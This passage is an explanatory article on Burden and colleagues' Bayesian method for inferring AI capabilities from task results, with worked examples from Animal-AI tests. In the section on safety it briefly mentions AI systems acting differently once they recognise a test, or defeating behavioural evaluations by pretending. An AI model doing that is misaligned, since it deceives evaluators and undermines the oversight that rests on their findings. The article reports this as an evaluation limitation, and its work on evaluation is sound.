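# John Burden's Bayesian method for inferring AI capabilities from task performance

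## Why a benchmark score does not show what a system can do

John Burden is a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who works on AI evaluation, the measurement of what AI systems can do and how they behave. His profile at the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence lists him as co-director of the Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, by Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (September 2023, revised October 2025), proposes a statistical method for inferring a system's capabilities from its successes and failures. The paper defines a capability as a property that cannot be observed directly and that determines how demanding a task the system can usually handle. The method produces a cognitive profile, an estimate of a system's capabilities,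 its biases and how erratic it is. It uses a measurement layout, a graph of probabilities that connects the profile and the recorded properties of each task to the results.

The paper opens with an agent that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. To succeed, the agent must behave as though the reward still exists while it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. It must also remember which wall to go to and navigate over ramps and around the wall. If the agent fails, nobody can tell from that failure alone which ability was missing. But if the same agent does well on tasks with complicated routes and on tasks that tax its memory, weak object permanence becomes the most likely explanation. One can then expect the agent to fail at other tasks that require a lot of object permanence.

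Burden and colleagues call this reasoning "triangulation". It works because tasks differ in their demands, meaning how much of each capability they require. Averaging over all the tasks loses those differences.

### What an average leaves out

Most AI evaluations report a single aggregate score, usually the share of benchmark tasks the system passed. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars that complete the same share of their journeys safely. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other drives fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An owner could make the first car much safer by leaving it at home in fog, but there is no similar rule for the second.

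The same paper has a simple example of how the choice of tasks drives the score. An agent reaches the reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. Add 1,000 trials in which the reward lies straight ahead and, if the agent passes them all, its success rate climbs to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the general form. For a finite set of test instances it comes to

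Ψ(π, M) = Σ p(μ) × ψ(π, μ)

where π is the system, M the task, μ one instance of the task, ψ(π, μ) the system's expected result on that instance, and p(μ) how often the instance turns up. Only ψ depends on the system. Whoever assembles the benchmark chooses p, and the people who later use the system may face a very different one.

Burden calls the alternative capability-oriented evaluation. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the 2023 paper on triangulation, had already discussed versions of the idea in 2017 under the names feature-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. He also wanted a "universal psychometrics" that could measure people, animals and any interactive computer system.

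In 2022, Burnell and colleagues tested the idea on real results from 68 entrants to a competition in Animal-AI, a simulated arena for animal-style problems. They looked at 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent only had to reach a reward in the open. For each task they recorded features that should matter (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind) and features that should not, such as the reward's colour. They then plotted each agent's success rate on a grid of reward size against distance. One entrant, Juohmaru, did well when rewards were large and close, and had predictable limits. The successes of another, Sparklemotion, followed no clear pattern. Burnell and colleagues describe the two as similar in overall success, but the similarity may be loose, since Juohmaru passed 54% of the 69 tasks that the 2023 paper kept and Sparklemotion passed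 36%.

The researchers also held back a quarter of the results to test predictions. Predictions based on each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time, while a decision tree given the agent's identity and three task features was wrong 20.6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the features, because the average-based predictor appears to guess at random in proportion to the agent's success rate, which produces more errors than always predicting the likelier outcome. The mean squared error, which scores the predicted probabilities themselves, fell only from 17.6% to 15.4%. The task features therefore improved prediction, but only modestly on tasks this simple.

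A larger group, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), then made the argument in *Science*. Their paper, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, cites a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. They want researchers to break results down by features of the task, build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for every test instance. An earlier analysis that they cite found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. They admit that annotating instances takes labour and that some patterns researchers find in small subsets of the data will be due to chance.

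### Burden's safety argument

Burden wants better evaluation for safety reasons. He argues that calling a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will behave in use. If the evaluation predicts this badly, developers may trust a safety technique that does not work, or conclude that a system has no tendency to deceive only because their tests did not elicit one. Either mistake can lead a hospital or police force to use an unsuitable system.

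The problem is harder for general-purpose systems because people use them for tasks unlike any in the test set. The number of instances needed to cover the possible tasks evenly grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Burden therefore wants to estimate a system's capabilities, which should stay the same when the proportion of easy instances changes. Anyone who knows the demands of a new task can use these capabilities to predict how the system will perform on it.

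A capability estimate is reliable only if the tests measure the capability they are supposed to measure, and Burden spends much of his paper on how often they do not. He imagines a program that must label film reviews as positive or negative. The program looks up each film's average rating online and reports that, so it could score quite well without any ability to read sentiment. A capability estimate from the same data would be just as wrong as the average score. Estimating capabilities also does not solve the problem of a system that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. For truly advanced systems, Burden finds it hard to imagine a purely behavioural test that a system could not defeat by pretending.

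Capability-oriented evaluation is still a minority practice. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six traditions. They placed 57% under benchmarking and 12% under construct-oriented evaluation, their term for work that infers underlying traits from results. They chose papers partly for variety, so these shares are a less reliable guide to the field as a whole. The gap probably exists partly because construct-oriented evaluation is demanding. By their account, it requires strong domain expertise and detailed mathematical modelling, and it relies on theories of human psychology that may not suit machines.

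### The case for a single number

Aggregate scores are popular for good reasons. They take almost no work to compute once someone has run the tests, they require no theory of what each task demands, and they make it easy to compare systems tested on the same tasks. When future tasks come from the same mix as the test, the average also predicts the overall success rate well, because p is the same for the test and the future tasks.

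The Animal-AI data give some support to using the plain average. In 2022, Burnell and colleagues computed an alternative score for each of 68 agents, giving every occupied cell of the grid equal weight, however many tasks it contained. This score correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so the plain average would have ranked those agents on those tasks nearly as well. The researchers reasonably expect the two scores to differ more when the mix of tasks changes, but many leaderboard users only want the ranking.

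The Epoch Capabilities Index makes a stronger case for a single number than any plain average could. The research group Epoch AI uses it to put AI models on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks behind it, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

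Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. If the slope were 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

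Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. The scale also remains usable once every model gets full marks on an old benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the approach to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress, and a profile with a dozen entries would be inconvenient for both.

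Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. It also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

In 2026 another group of researchers extended the index to four skill axes while trying to place people on the same scale as AI models. Most people score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on tests like GPQA, which asks hard science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ordering can fit both. The researchers labelled the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy QA (mostly older question-answering tests). This version predicted left-out scores better than a single axis did.

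However, the average test-taker had only about six scores, and 94% of the table was empty. The model did not converge on one set of axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. Benchmark scores seem to reflect more than one dimension, but benchmark totals are a poor basis for identifying those dimensions.

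### Estimates that depend on who else took the test

The index and its extension both use tools from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. One of these tools, factor analysis, starts from the scores of many people on many tests. Suppose people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at reading comprehension, while skill at mentally rotating shapes varies separately. Factor analysis accounts for this pattern with a few hidden factors, which the researcher then names, such as verbal ability.

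Item response theory assigns a difficulty to every question and an ability to every person. It models the chance of a right answer as an S-shaped curve that rises as the person's ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. Epoch AI's formula uses the same curve, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Traditionally, the difficulties come from the test-takers' answers, so a question counts as hard if many of them get it wrong.

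Populational methods estimate abilities by comparing many people or systems with one another. Burden and colleagues object in their 2023 paper that these estimates depend on the sample. Adding new systems to the data may change the estimated difficulty of an old question and the estimated ability of a system that has not changed. This is tolerable for schoolchildren, because next year's pupils will be much like this year's, but AI systems change constantly and there are few of them at the frontier. Burden adds that nobody knows which models, if any, are alike enough to count as one population.

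Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's value on the index may shift when new results come in for other models, but describes the shifts as slight. That is plausible as long as new systems struggle with the same questions as the old ones. The problem is more serious when a different sort of test-taker is added, such as people, because a benchmark that is hard for the models may be trivial for a person. To keep a single scale when they tried to add people to the index, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

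The 2023 paper takes the demands from the task itself. A reward 30 units away is farther than one 10 units away, regardless of which agent is looking for it or how many others have tried. An evaluator can therefore estimate a system's profile from that system's results alone, but needs a larger number of varied instances and must know beforehand which properties of a task matter. Epoch AI fits its index with PyMC, the same software that Burden and colleagues used, so the dispute is not over Bayesian statistics.

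Other researchers disagree about how much to take from human testing. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, favour using psychometrics to estimate each question's characteristics and select questions suited to each model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) calls for tests specific to AI, though it allows that these might build on psychometric methods of constructing and validating tests.

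### A laboratory from animal research

Burden and colleagues looked to the branch of psychology that studies animal minds. Its researchers often have only a few subjects and cannot put questions to them. They compensate by varying the task systematically, adding controls, and crediting an animal with a higher ability only after ruling out simpler explanations.

The Animal-AI environment lets researchers run such experiments on software. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arena 40 units square, with a spherical agent one unit across. The agent can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It gains points by reaching rewards, which represent food, and loses them by touching objects that represent unpleasant stimuli such as electric shocks. In most tasks it also loses a little with every time step. Experimenters add ramps, blocks,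 tunnels and movable boxes to the arena, and set the number of points needed to pass.

The first collection of tests had 300 tasks, each in three variants. Almost all were adapted from published animal experiments, and they ranged from simply retrieving a reward to using tools. They formed the test set of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that first ran in 2019, and entrants had to build their agents without seeing the tasks.

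Tests of object permanence are one example of this borrowing. Psychologists have hidden rewards in cups and watched where infants, several primate species and four parrot species searched. In one Animal-AI version, the agent cannot move until a green sphere has dropped behind a blue wall. Some animal experiments are harder to transfer. One study found signs of object permanence in chicks a few days old by relying on their instinct to follow an object they have imprinted on. Burden points out that AI systems have no such instinct, so an experimenter would first have to create an equivalent. The simulation does offer precision that is hard to get with live animals, because the experimenter sets the size and position of every reward and obstacle and so has an exact record of the properties used to work out each task's demands.

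## How the method infers capabilities from successes and failures

Experimenters who know the exact demands of every task can compare tasks that differ in only one of them, and triangulation depends on comparisons of this kind. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose an agent has failed to fetch a reward from behind a wall, and that it has exactly one of two weaknesses: it lacks object permanence, or it cannot navigate the route. Both explanations start at 50%. Both explain the failure equally well, so both stay at 50%. The experimenter then sets the same route with the reward in plain view. An agent that only lacks object permanence has a 0.9 chance of passing this task, and an agent that cannot navigate has a 0.1 chance. If the agent passes, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that it lacks object permanence at

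(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the agent had failed again, the same calculation would have given 0.1.

The answer depends on which explanations are considered. For example, the agent might have failed because it forgot which wall to go to. A visible reward doesn't require memory, so a forgetful agent would also have a 0.9 chance of passing that task. If all three explanations start at one third, then after the pass, poor object permanence and poor memory are each about 47% likely, and poor navigation is about 5% likely. To tell the first two apart, the experimenter needs another task, perhaps one that hides the reward only for a moment.

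Burden and colleagues therefore require a set of tasks that together control for the alternative explanations. They also describe how a pass can mislead. An agent that watches a reward roll left behind a screen and then retrieves it may have object permanence, or it may just have learned in training that going forwards and then turning left tends to lead to a reward.

The full method applies this reasoning to quantities instead of yes-or-no weaknesses, and to dozens or thousands of results at once.

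### The cognitive profile and the measurement layout

A cognitive profile has three parts, which Burden and colleagues write as ⟨C, B, R⟩. C is a list of capability levels. B is a list of biases, which are preferences or limitations that affect the results even though the task does not call for them, such as a tendency to turn right. R is robustness, which covers the variation that the capabilities and biases leave unexplained.

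In the measurement layout, an arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on A, and the arrows never form a loop. The graph has three kinds of node:

- Metafeatures are the recorded properties of a task instance, such as the distance to the reward. They enter as fixed numbers.
- Cognitive profile nodes are the unknown capabilities, biases and noise. Each starts with a prior, a spread of values considered possible before any results come in. Burden and colleagues keep the priors vague so that the results do most of the work.
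- Derived nodes combine the other two. One of them is the observed pass or fail, where all the arrows end. The rest are intermediate quantities that nobody observes, such as the chance that the agent navigates well enough on this particular instance.

The formulas that connect the nodes are the linking functions. The most common one takes the difference between a capability and a demand and turns it into a probability with the logistic function σ:

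chance of meeting the demand = σ(capability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this method, a capability is the level of demand that the system meets half the time, provided nothing else about the task hinders it. If the capability is one unit higher than the demand, the chance of success is 73%, and if it is three units higher, the chance is 95%. The method subtracts the demand from the capability, so both are measured in the same unit. Burden and colleagues describe an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres. It does very well when the reward is much closer than that, succeeds about half the time at 20 metres, and fails when the reward is much farther away.

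The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, uses the same curve. As Junker and Sijtsma (2001) write it, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty.

Most tasks make several demands, and the evaluator has to decide how to combine the chances of meeting each one. Burden and colleagues multiply them when the capabilities are non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. An agent with a 0.9 chance of navigating well enough and a 0.1 chance of seeing the reward then has a 0.09 chance of success. Where one strength can substitute for another, they would add the chances. This might apply to an agent that could find its way either by landmarks or by remembering the route. A generalised mean covers cases in between. Biases go inside the logistic function, as σ(capability − demand + bias), because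 they make a particular demand easier or harder to meet.

Because the method multiplies the chances of success for each capability, adding a capability to the layout lowers the predicted success rate unless the other estimates rise to compensate. For example, two chances of 0.9 multiply to 0.81, but seven multiply to 0.48.

A measurement layout represents capability and performance as separate nodes, a distinction that matters to these researchers. Two of them also contributed to *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes the routine conflation of terms such as "capabilities" and "propensities" with observable performance.

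### The layout for the Animal-AI Olympics

Burden and colleagues first built a layout for the 69 simple tasks they kept from the Animal-AI Olympics. The formulas below come from the 2023 version of the paper. The 8 October 2025 revision has a new abstract and adds an appendix on psychometric principles.

The layout uses four metafeatures. Distance runs from 0 to 5.3. Size demand runs from 0 to 1.9, with higher numbers for smaller rewards. "Behind" is 1 if the reward starts behind the agent, 0.5 if it starts to one side and 0 if it starts in front. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for centred. The cognitive profile also has four elements:

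| Element of the profile | Range | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability | 0 to 5.3 | Uniform |
| Visual ability | 0 to 1.9 | Uniform |
| Left-right bias | Any number; positive means right | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Noise | 0 to 1 | Uniform |

Three formulas connect them to the result:

navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

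visual performance = σ(visual ability − size demand)

chance of success = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × ν

A reward behind the agent is therefore treated as if it were 1.5 times its actual distance away. The bias helps when the reward is on the agent's preferred side and hurts when it is on the other side. The last formula mixes the prediction from the two abilities with a constant, ν, which Burden and colleagues set to one minus the agent's average success rate.

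For Juohmaru, the entrant that did well on large, close rewards, the method estimated a navigation ability of 2.50, a visual ability of 0.92 and noise of 0.26. Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks, so ν is 0.46. For a reward straight ahead at a distance of 2.0, with a size demand of 0.5, navigation performance is σ(2.50 − 2.0), or 0.62, and visual performance is σ(0.92 − 0.5), or 0.60. Their product is 0.376, so the chance of success is 0.74 × 0.376 + 0.26 × 0.46, or about 0.40.

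If the same reward starts behind Juohmaru, the effective distance rises to 3.0, navigation performance falls to σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, and the chance of success falls to about 0.29. If the reward starts to one side, the chance is about 0.36 on the right and 0.33 on the left, because Juohmaru has a slight bias to the right (0.14).

The constant ν is an odd choice because it makes noise pull predictions towards the agent's failure rate. If noise stands for success and failure unrelated to the task, one would expect it to pull them towards the agent's average success rate. For Juohmaru this hardly matters, since using 0.54 instead of 0.46 would raise the first prediction only from 0.40 to 0.42. It matters a good deal for an agent with a very high or very low success rate. When Burden and colleagues later tested synthetic agents, one that passed a tenth of its tasks purely at random got a noise estimate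 of only 0.11. This follows from the formula, because the agent's failure rate was 0.9, and 0.11 × 0.9 is about a tenth. A low noise estimate therefore does not always mean that an agent behaves consistently.

### From results to a profile, and from a profile to predictions

In practice, unlike in the worked example, the evaluator knows the results and has to infer the profile, which Burden and colleagues call backward inference. For any candidate profile, the formulas give a chance of success on each of the 69 tasks. The evaluator takes that chance where the agent passed and one minus that chance where it failed, then multiplies the 69 numbers together. The product measures how well the candidate fits the results. The evaluator then weights it by the prior and rescales so that the probabilities of all possible profiles add up to one. The result is the posterior, which shows how plausible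 each profile is given the results.

A single result changes the capability estimate only slightly. Juohmaru's estimated profile can be compared with an otherwise identical one that has a navigation ability of 4.0. On the task with the reward straight ahead, the stronger profile has a 0.51 chance of success and the weaker one 0.40, so a pass favours the stronger profile by a factor of only about 1.3. The estimate becomes precise only after many such results. Tasks near the agent's limit are the most useful, because an agent will almost always pass a task far below its limit and fail one far above it, whatever its exact ability. Burden and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating on instances around the demand thresholds.

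The rescaling step requires an integral over all possible profiles, which is intractable for complicated layouts. Burden and colleagues therefore approximate the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm in PyMC. It draws samples from the space of possible profiles, taking more where the fit is better. It follows smooth paths and stops each one when it starts to double back, hence the name. This requires formulas without sudden jumps, so they write a logical "and" as a product and use generalised means in place of maximums and minimums. For each entrant, they ran two chains of samples, discarded the first 1,000 draws while the sampler adjusted itself, and kept the next 1,000. They ran all of this on the free tier of Google's Colaboratory.

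Forward inference uses the profile to predict the chance of success on a new task. The evaluator records the task's metafeatures and applies the formulas. Uncertainty in the profile makes the prediction uncertain too. Juohmaru's navigation ability has a standard deviation of 1.08, so a value of 1.42 or 3.58 would not be surprising. With the other estimates unchanged, these values give chances of success of 0.28 and 0.49 on the task with the reward straight ahead.

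The same layout is used to infer capabilities and to predict performance, so a mistake in it affects both. If being behind the agent doubles an object's effective distance but the layout assumes a smaller increase, the estimate of the agent's navigation ability will be too low or the estimate of its noise too high, and the error will carry into the predictions.

### What one system's results can and cannot supply

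Burden and colleagues claim to need only one system's results, which is true of the fitting. They define the measurement layout once and run the inference separately for each system, so Juohmaru's profile would be the same if the other 67 entrants had never competed. But psychometrics uses data from a population for several purposes, and an evaluator using a measurement layout has to rely on assumptions for most of them.

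The method has to establish how much each feature of a task contributes to its difficulty. Psychometricians have long broken difficulty down into features. The linear logistic test model, which Junker and Sijtsma mention, treats a question's difficulty as a weighted sum of its features, with weights normally estimated from many people's answers. In the Olympics layout, Burden and colleagues choose the weights themselves. They assume that a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away, and they apply the same rule to every entrant.

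The method also has to establish how abruptly success gives way to failure. Epoch AI estimates a slope for each benchmark from the scores of many models. The Olympics formulas have no adjustable slope, so the choice of unit determines how abrupt the change is. If distance were recorded in centimetres, the agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres would go from near-certain success to near-certain failure within a few centimetres of its limit. In kilometres, the same formula would give it almost the same chance of reaching a reward at its feet as one 40 metres away.

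In the Olympics layout, visual ability cannot exceed 1.9 and the size demand cannot fall below 0, so neither visual performance nor a strong agent's predicted chance of success can exceed σ(1.9), or about 0.87. Yet the best entrants passed 99% of the tasks. Burden and colleagues allow linking functions to rescale their inputs, and a steeper slope for vision would remove the ceiling, but the printed formulas do not include such a slope.

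Somebody also has to choose the metafeatures. For the Olympics, Burden and colleagues followed the 2022 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which drew on the competition's results. So although they fitted each profile separately, population data probably helped shape the profiles' layout.

A more practical limit is that the method needs many varied instances. Juohmaru's results suggest that 69 may be too few even for a profile with four elements. They changed the estimate of its visual ability only slightly, from 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.55 under the uniform prior to 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.44. They narrowed the estimate of its navigation ability more, reducing the standard deviation from 1.53 to 1.08. The uncertainty may partly remain because better vision combined with worse navigation could explain much the same results. If so, the evaluator knows more about the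 combination than about either ability, and needs tasks that vary distance and size more independently to separate them.

*Here's an interesting pair*, a newsletter item on the paper, describes the method as "not purely data-driven" because users have to supply their own hypothesis about the cognitive demands. It still judges the method favourably because users get flexible ways to examine an agent. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a 2026 position paper, goes further and argues that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of capability. On that view, someone who uses a plain average also relies on assumptions but leaves them unstated. This seems right, and measurement layouts have a real advantage because a critic can dispute a particular arrow or formula, though the stated assumptions may still be wrong.

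Burden and colleagues propose choosing a layout iteratively. They write that if the posterior remains wide, either there are too few instances or the layout lacks an important capability or bias, and the evaluator should collect more results or revise the layout. To keep the number of unknowns manageable, they suggest estimating each capability on simple tasks before using tasks that combine several. They regard the need for detailed domain knowledge and well-built test batteries as the biggest challenge, and concede that both can be expensive.

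The procedure is sensible, but it catches only some mistakes. A wide posterior is a sign that something is missing from the layout, but a posterior may also be narrow when the true explanation is missing, simply because one of the included explanations fits far better than the others. For example, the agent that has learned to go forwards and turn left could receive a high and confident estimate of object permanence if every hidden reward happened to be on the left. Something similar happened with two of the synthetic agents, which always went to where they had last seen the reward. An evaluator who keeps revising the layout until its posteriors become narrow may also find one that fits the results by luck. Predicting results kept out of the fitting guards against that, and agents with known abilities provide a direct check on the estimates.

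## What the two Animal-AI tests found

Burden and colleagues fitted profiles to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, whose true abilities nobody knew, and used the profiles to predict results they had held back. They then invented 30 agents with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities from the agents' results alone.

### Real entrants with unknown abilities

Most of the entrants were neural networks that had learned by trial and error, but Burden and colleagues had no details of their design. For the strongest and weakest entrants, the profiles add little to the success rates. Trrrrr, the winner of the competition, passed 99% of the 69 tasks, and its estimates were near the top of both scales (4.79 out of 5.3 for navigation, 1.85 out of 1.9 for vision). The weakest entrant, ice-play, passed 4%, and its estimates were close to zero.

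In the middle of the table, Juohmaru's failures follow the demands of the tasks, while those of Sparklemotion, which passed 36%, follow no clear pattern. The method gave Sparklemotion a navigation ability of 0.40 and a visual ability of 0.59, both lower than Juohmaru's. Their noise estimates are similar (0.31 for Sparklemotion and 0.26 for Juohmaru), but their full profiles give different predictions when put through the layout's formulas. Juohmaru's predicted chance of success falls from 0.59 for a large reward half a unit straight ahead to 0.14 for the smallest reward five units away. Sparklemotion's falls only from 0.41 to 0.20, so its profile describes an agent whose results depend less on the task.

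That profile may have missed a left-right bias. In 2022, Burnell and colleagues reported that Sparklemotion did much better with rewards on one side, although their text and appendix give different sides. The layout includes a term for this bias, but its estimate for Sparklemotion was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Perhaps the pattern was weaker in these 69 tasks than in the 99 tasks of the earlier analysis. In general, so few results gave the method little information about bias. The strongest estimated bias, for an entrant called Thursday, was 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.76, so even that could plausibly be zero.

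To test the predictions, Burden and colleagues held out a random 20% of the tasks, fitted each profile to the rest, and computed the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Each held-out set contained only about 14 of the 69 tasks, so they repeated this 15 times and averaged the scores. The layout predicted better than the aggregate score for entrants with success rates between about 0.2 and 0.7. Outside that range there is little room for improvement, because always predicting 0.95 for an agent that passes 95% of its tasks already gives a Brier score of about 0.05.

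About half of the entrants fall in the range where the layout did better. Eleven of these have the same 26% success rate and almost identical profiles, probably because several teams submitted much the same agent, so the result is based on fewer distinct agents than it seems. The test was also fairly easy for the layout, because the 69 tasks are 23 designs in three variants each, and nearly every held-out task closely resembled one used for fitting.

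Even a harder prediction test could not show that the estimates are correct, because there is no independent measure of the agents' abilities to compare them with. The entrant AirbrainNM passed 54% of the tasks, the same share as Juohmaru. According to the profiles, it navigates worse than Juohmaru (1.50 against 2.50) and sees better (1.32 against 0.92), but the standard deviations are so large that the two agents could easily have the same abilities.

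### Thirty agents with known abilities

For the second test, Burden and colleagues needed agents whose abilities they knew. Training real agents to have specified strengths and weaknesses would have been extremely difficult, so they created synthetic ones. They split into two teams. Team A wrote the rules for 30 agents and generated their results. Team B, without seeing the rules, built a measurement layout and tried to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses. Both teams knew the test battery well, which probably made Team B's job easier than an outside evaluator's would be.

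The battery was O-PIAAGETS, a large collection of Animal-AI tasks for testing object permanence. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 instances from it, including three kinds of object permanence test:

- In the cup task, adapted from a test for primates, the agent watches a reward drop behind one of three walls and then chooses a ramp. It cannot come back from the wrong one, so it gets a single guess.
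- In the grid task, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- In the chick task, adapted from an experiment on young chicks, a reward rolls away and the lights go out. In the dark it veers to one side and ends up behind a wall. When the lights come back on, the agent has to work out where the reward could be.

Each kind of task has control versions with the same general set-up but the reward in view, for example behind transparent walls or in shallow holes. An agent that fails the controls too may simply be bad at climbing ramps or avoiding lava. Simpler tasks test those basic skills directly.

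Team A had four types of agent. The five "reference" agents included one that passed everything and one that passed half of its tasks at random. Eleven "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but also a specific weakness. Agent 6, for example, had a 0.95 chance of passing any instance without lava and a 0.1 chance of passing any with it. Twelve "context-specific" agents could pass some kinds of object permanence test but not others. The last two, the "fraudsters", used a trick that looks like object permanence on most tasks.

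Each of these agents was a rule that assigned a chance of success to every instance. Team A generated their passes and failures from those chances, not from runs in an arena.

Team B's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. It also had a left-right bias and a noise level. When something hides the reward, the chance of meeting the object permanence demand is

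memory performance × σ(object permanence − places × time out of sight)

where "places" is the number of alternative places the reward could be. With four such places and two seconds out of sight, the demand is 8. If nothing hides the reward, the chance is 1. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix would make performance fall as object permanence rises, which looks like a sign error.) Burden and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually treat object permanence as something an animal has or lacks, so this scale of seconds multiplied by places is their own construction.

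### How much Team B recovered

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, including all five reference agents and most of the Achilles heel agents. The layout estimated agent 6's ability to cope with lava at 0.08 out of 1, close to what the rule implies, and its abilities with ramps and platforms as near-perfect. The 75% figure is rough because Burden and colleagues judged the matches themselves on a graded scale from good to bad.

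They also compared the estimated abilities with the values that Team A had assigned. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for each ability on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is limited to the 13 agents whose rules used only features in Team B's layout.

| Ability | Error, all 30 agents | Error, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
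| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

When the layout contained the right features, the error for object permanence fell by more than half. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method can measure a capability as well as predict results. But the error for vision rose from 0.16 to 0.24, the error for memory hardly changed, and the error for ramps was still large at 0.27. Burden and colleagues also give no baseline. Most of the synthetic agents had only one or two weaknesses, so guessing full marks for every agent on every ability would often have been right.

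Some of Team B's mistakes came from features it had left out of the layout. Agent 8 nearly always failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green, but the layout did not include colour, so Team B concluded that the agent had a slight problem with lava. Other mistakes came from the way the layout connects capabilities. Agent 17 had poor memory, and because the formula for object permanence includes memory, Team B judged its object permanence to be slightly weak as well.

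Burden and colleagues argue that the omissions show a strength of the method, because an imperfect layout still produced useful profiles and predictions. This is fair for most of the agents, but a developer who acted on agent 8's profile would spend time on how it handles lava and leave the real fault unfixed.

### Predictions for the synthetic agents

Burden and colleagues again fitted the profiles to 80% of the instances and predicted the other 20%. The layout predicted better than the aggregate score, as measured by a lower Brier score, for 21 of the 30 agents, tied for four and did worse for five. In the main text, they call the layout "consistently" better, which is too strong, but the gains were much larger than the losses. The mean Brier score across the 30 agents was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the aggregate.

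| Agent | Rule | Layout | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes everything | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| 5 | Passes 90% at random | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| 6 | Usually fails with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| 15 | Fraudster | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 23 | Passes object permanence tests only with cups | 0.012 | 0.250 |

Agent 6 shows the method at its best. It passed 53% of its tasks, so its aggregate score predicts each result little better than a coin flip. Because Team A's rule leaves some results to chance, even someone who knew the rule could expect a Brier score of about 0.07. The layout matched that score.

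Agent 5 had a 0.9 chance of passing every instance, whatever the demands, so no method can be expected to beat the plain average. Burden and colleagues suggest that the layout did worse because there were too few instances to move its vague prior to such an extreme success rate. This seems unlikely, since each profile was fitted to roughly 1,750 results. A better explanation is that the printed formulas cap visual performance, as they do in the Olympics layout. Here, even an agent with perfect vision has a visual performance of at most σ(6 − 4.5), or 0.82, for a reward of size 0.5. The same cap would explain why the layout's predicted chance of success for agent 1, which never failed, was below 1.

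The Brier score combines calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, with refinement, which measures how well the predictions separate likely passes from likely failures. The aggregate score was almost perfectly calibrated because the held-out instances came from the same mix as the rest. The layout was never better calibrated than the aggregate score, so its advantage came entirely from refinement.

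Burden and colleagues expect the layout's advantage over the aggregate score to grow when the mix of tasks changes. They argue that if the easy instances were removed, the layout would predict about as well as before, while the aggregate score would lose its calibration. This is plausible, but they did not report an experiment testing it. They also compared the layout only with the aggregate score, which cannot use information about the individual task.

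### Good predictions from a wrong profile

The layout achieved its lowest (best) Brier score on Agent 23, but the agent's inferred profile was wrong. Team A's rule made the agent pass the navigation and cup tasks and fail the rest. Team B had not included task type in the layout, so it concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and could not handle platforms.

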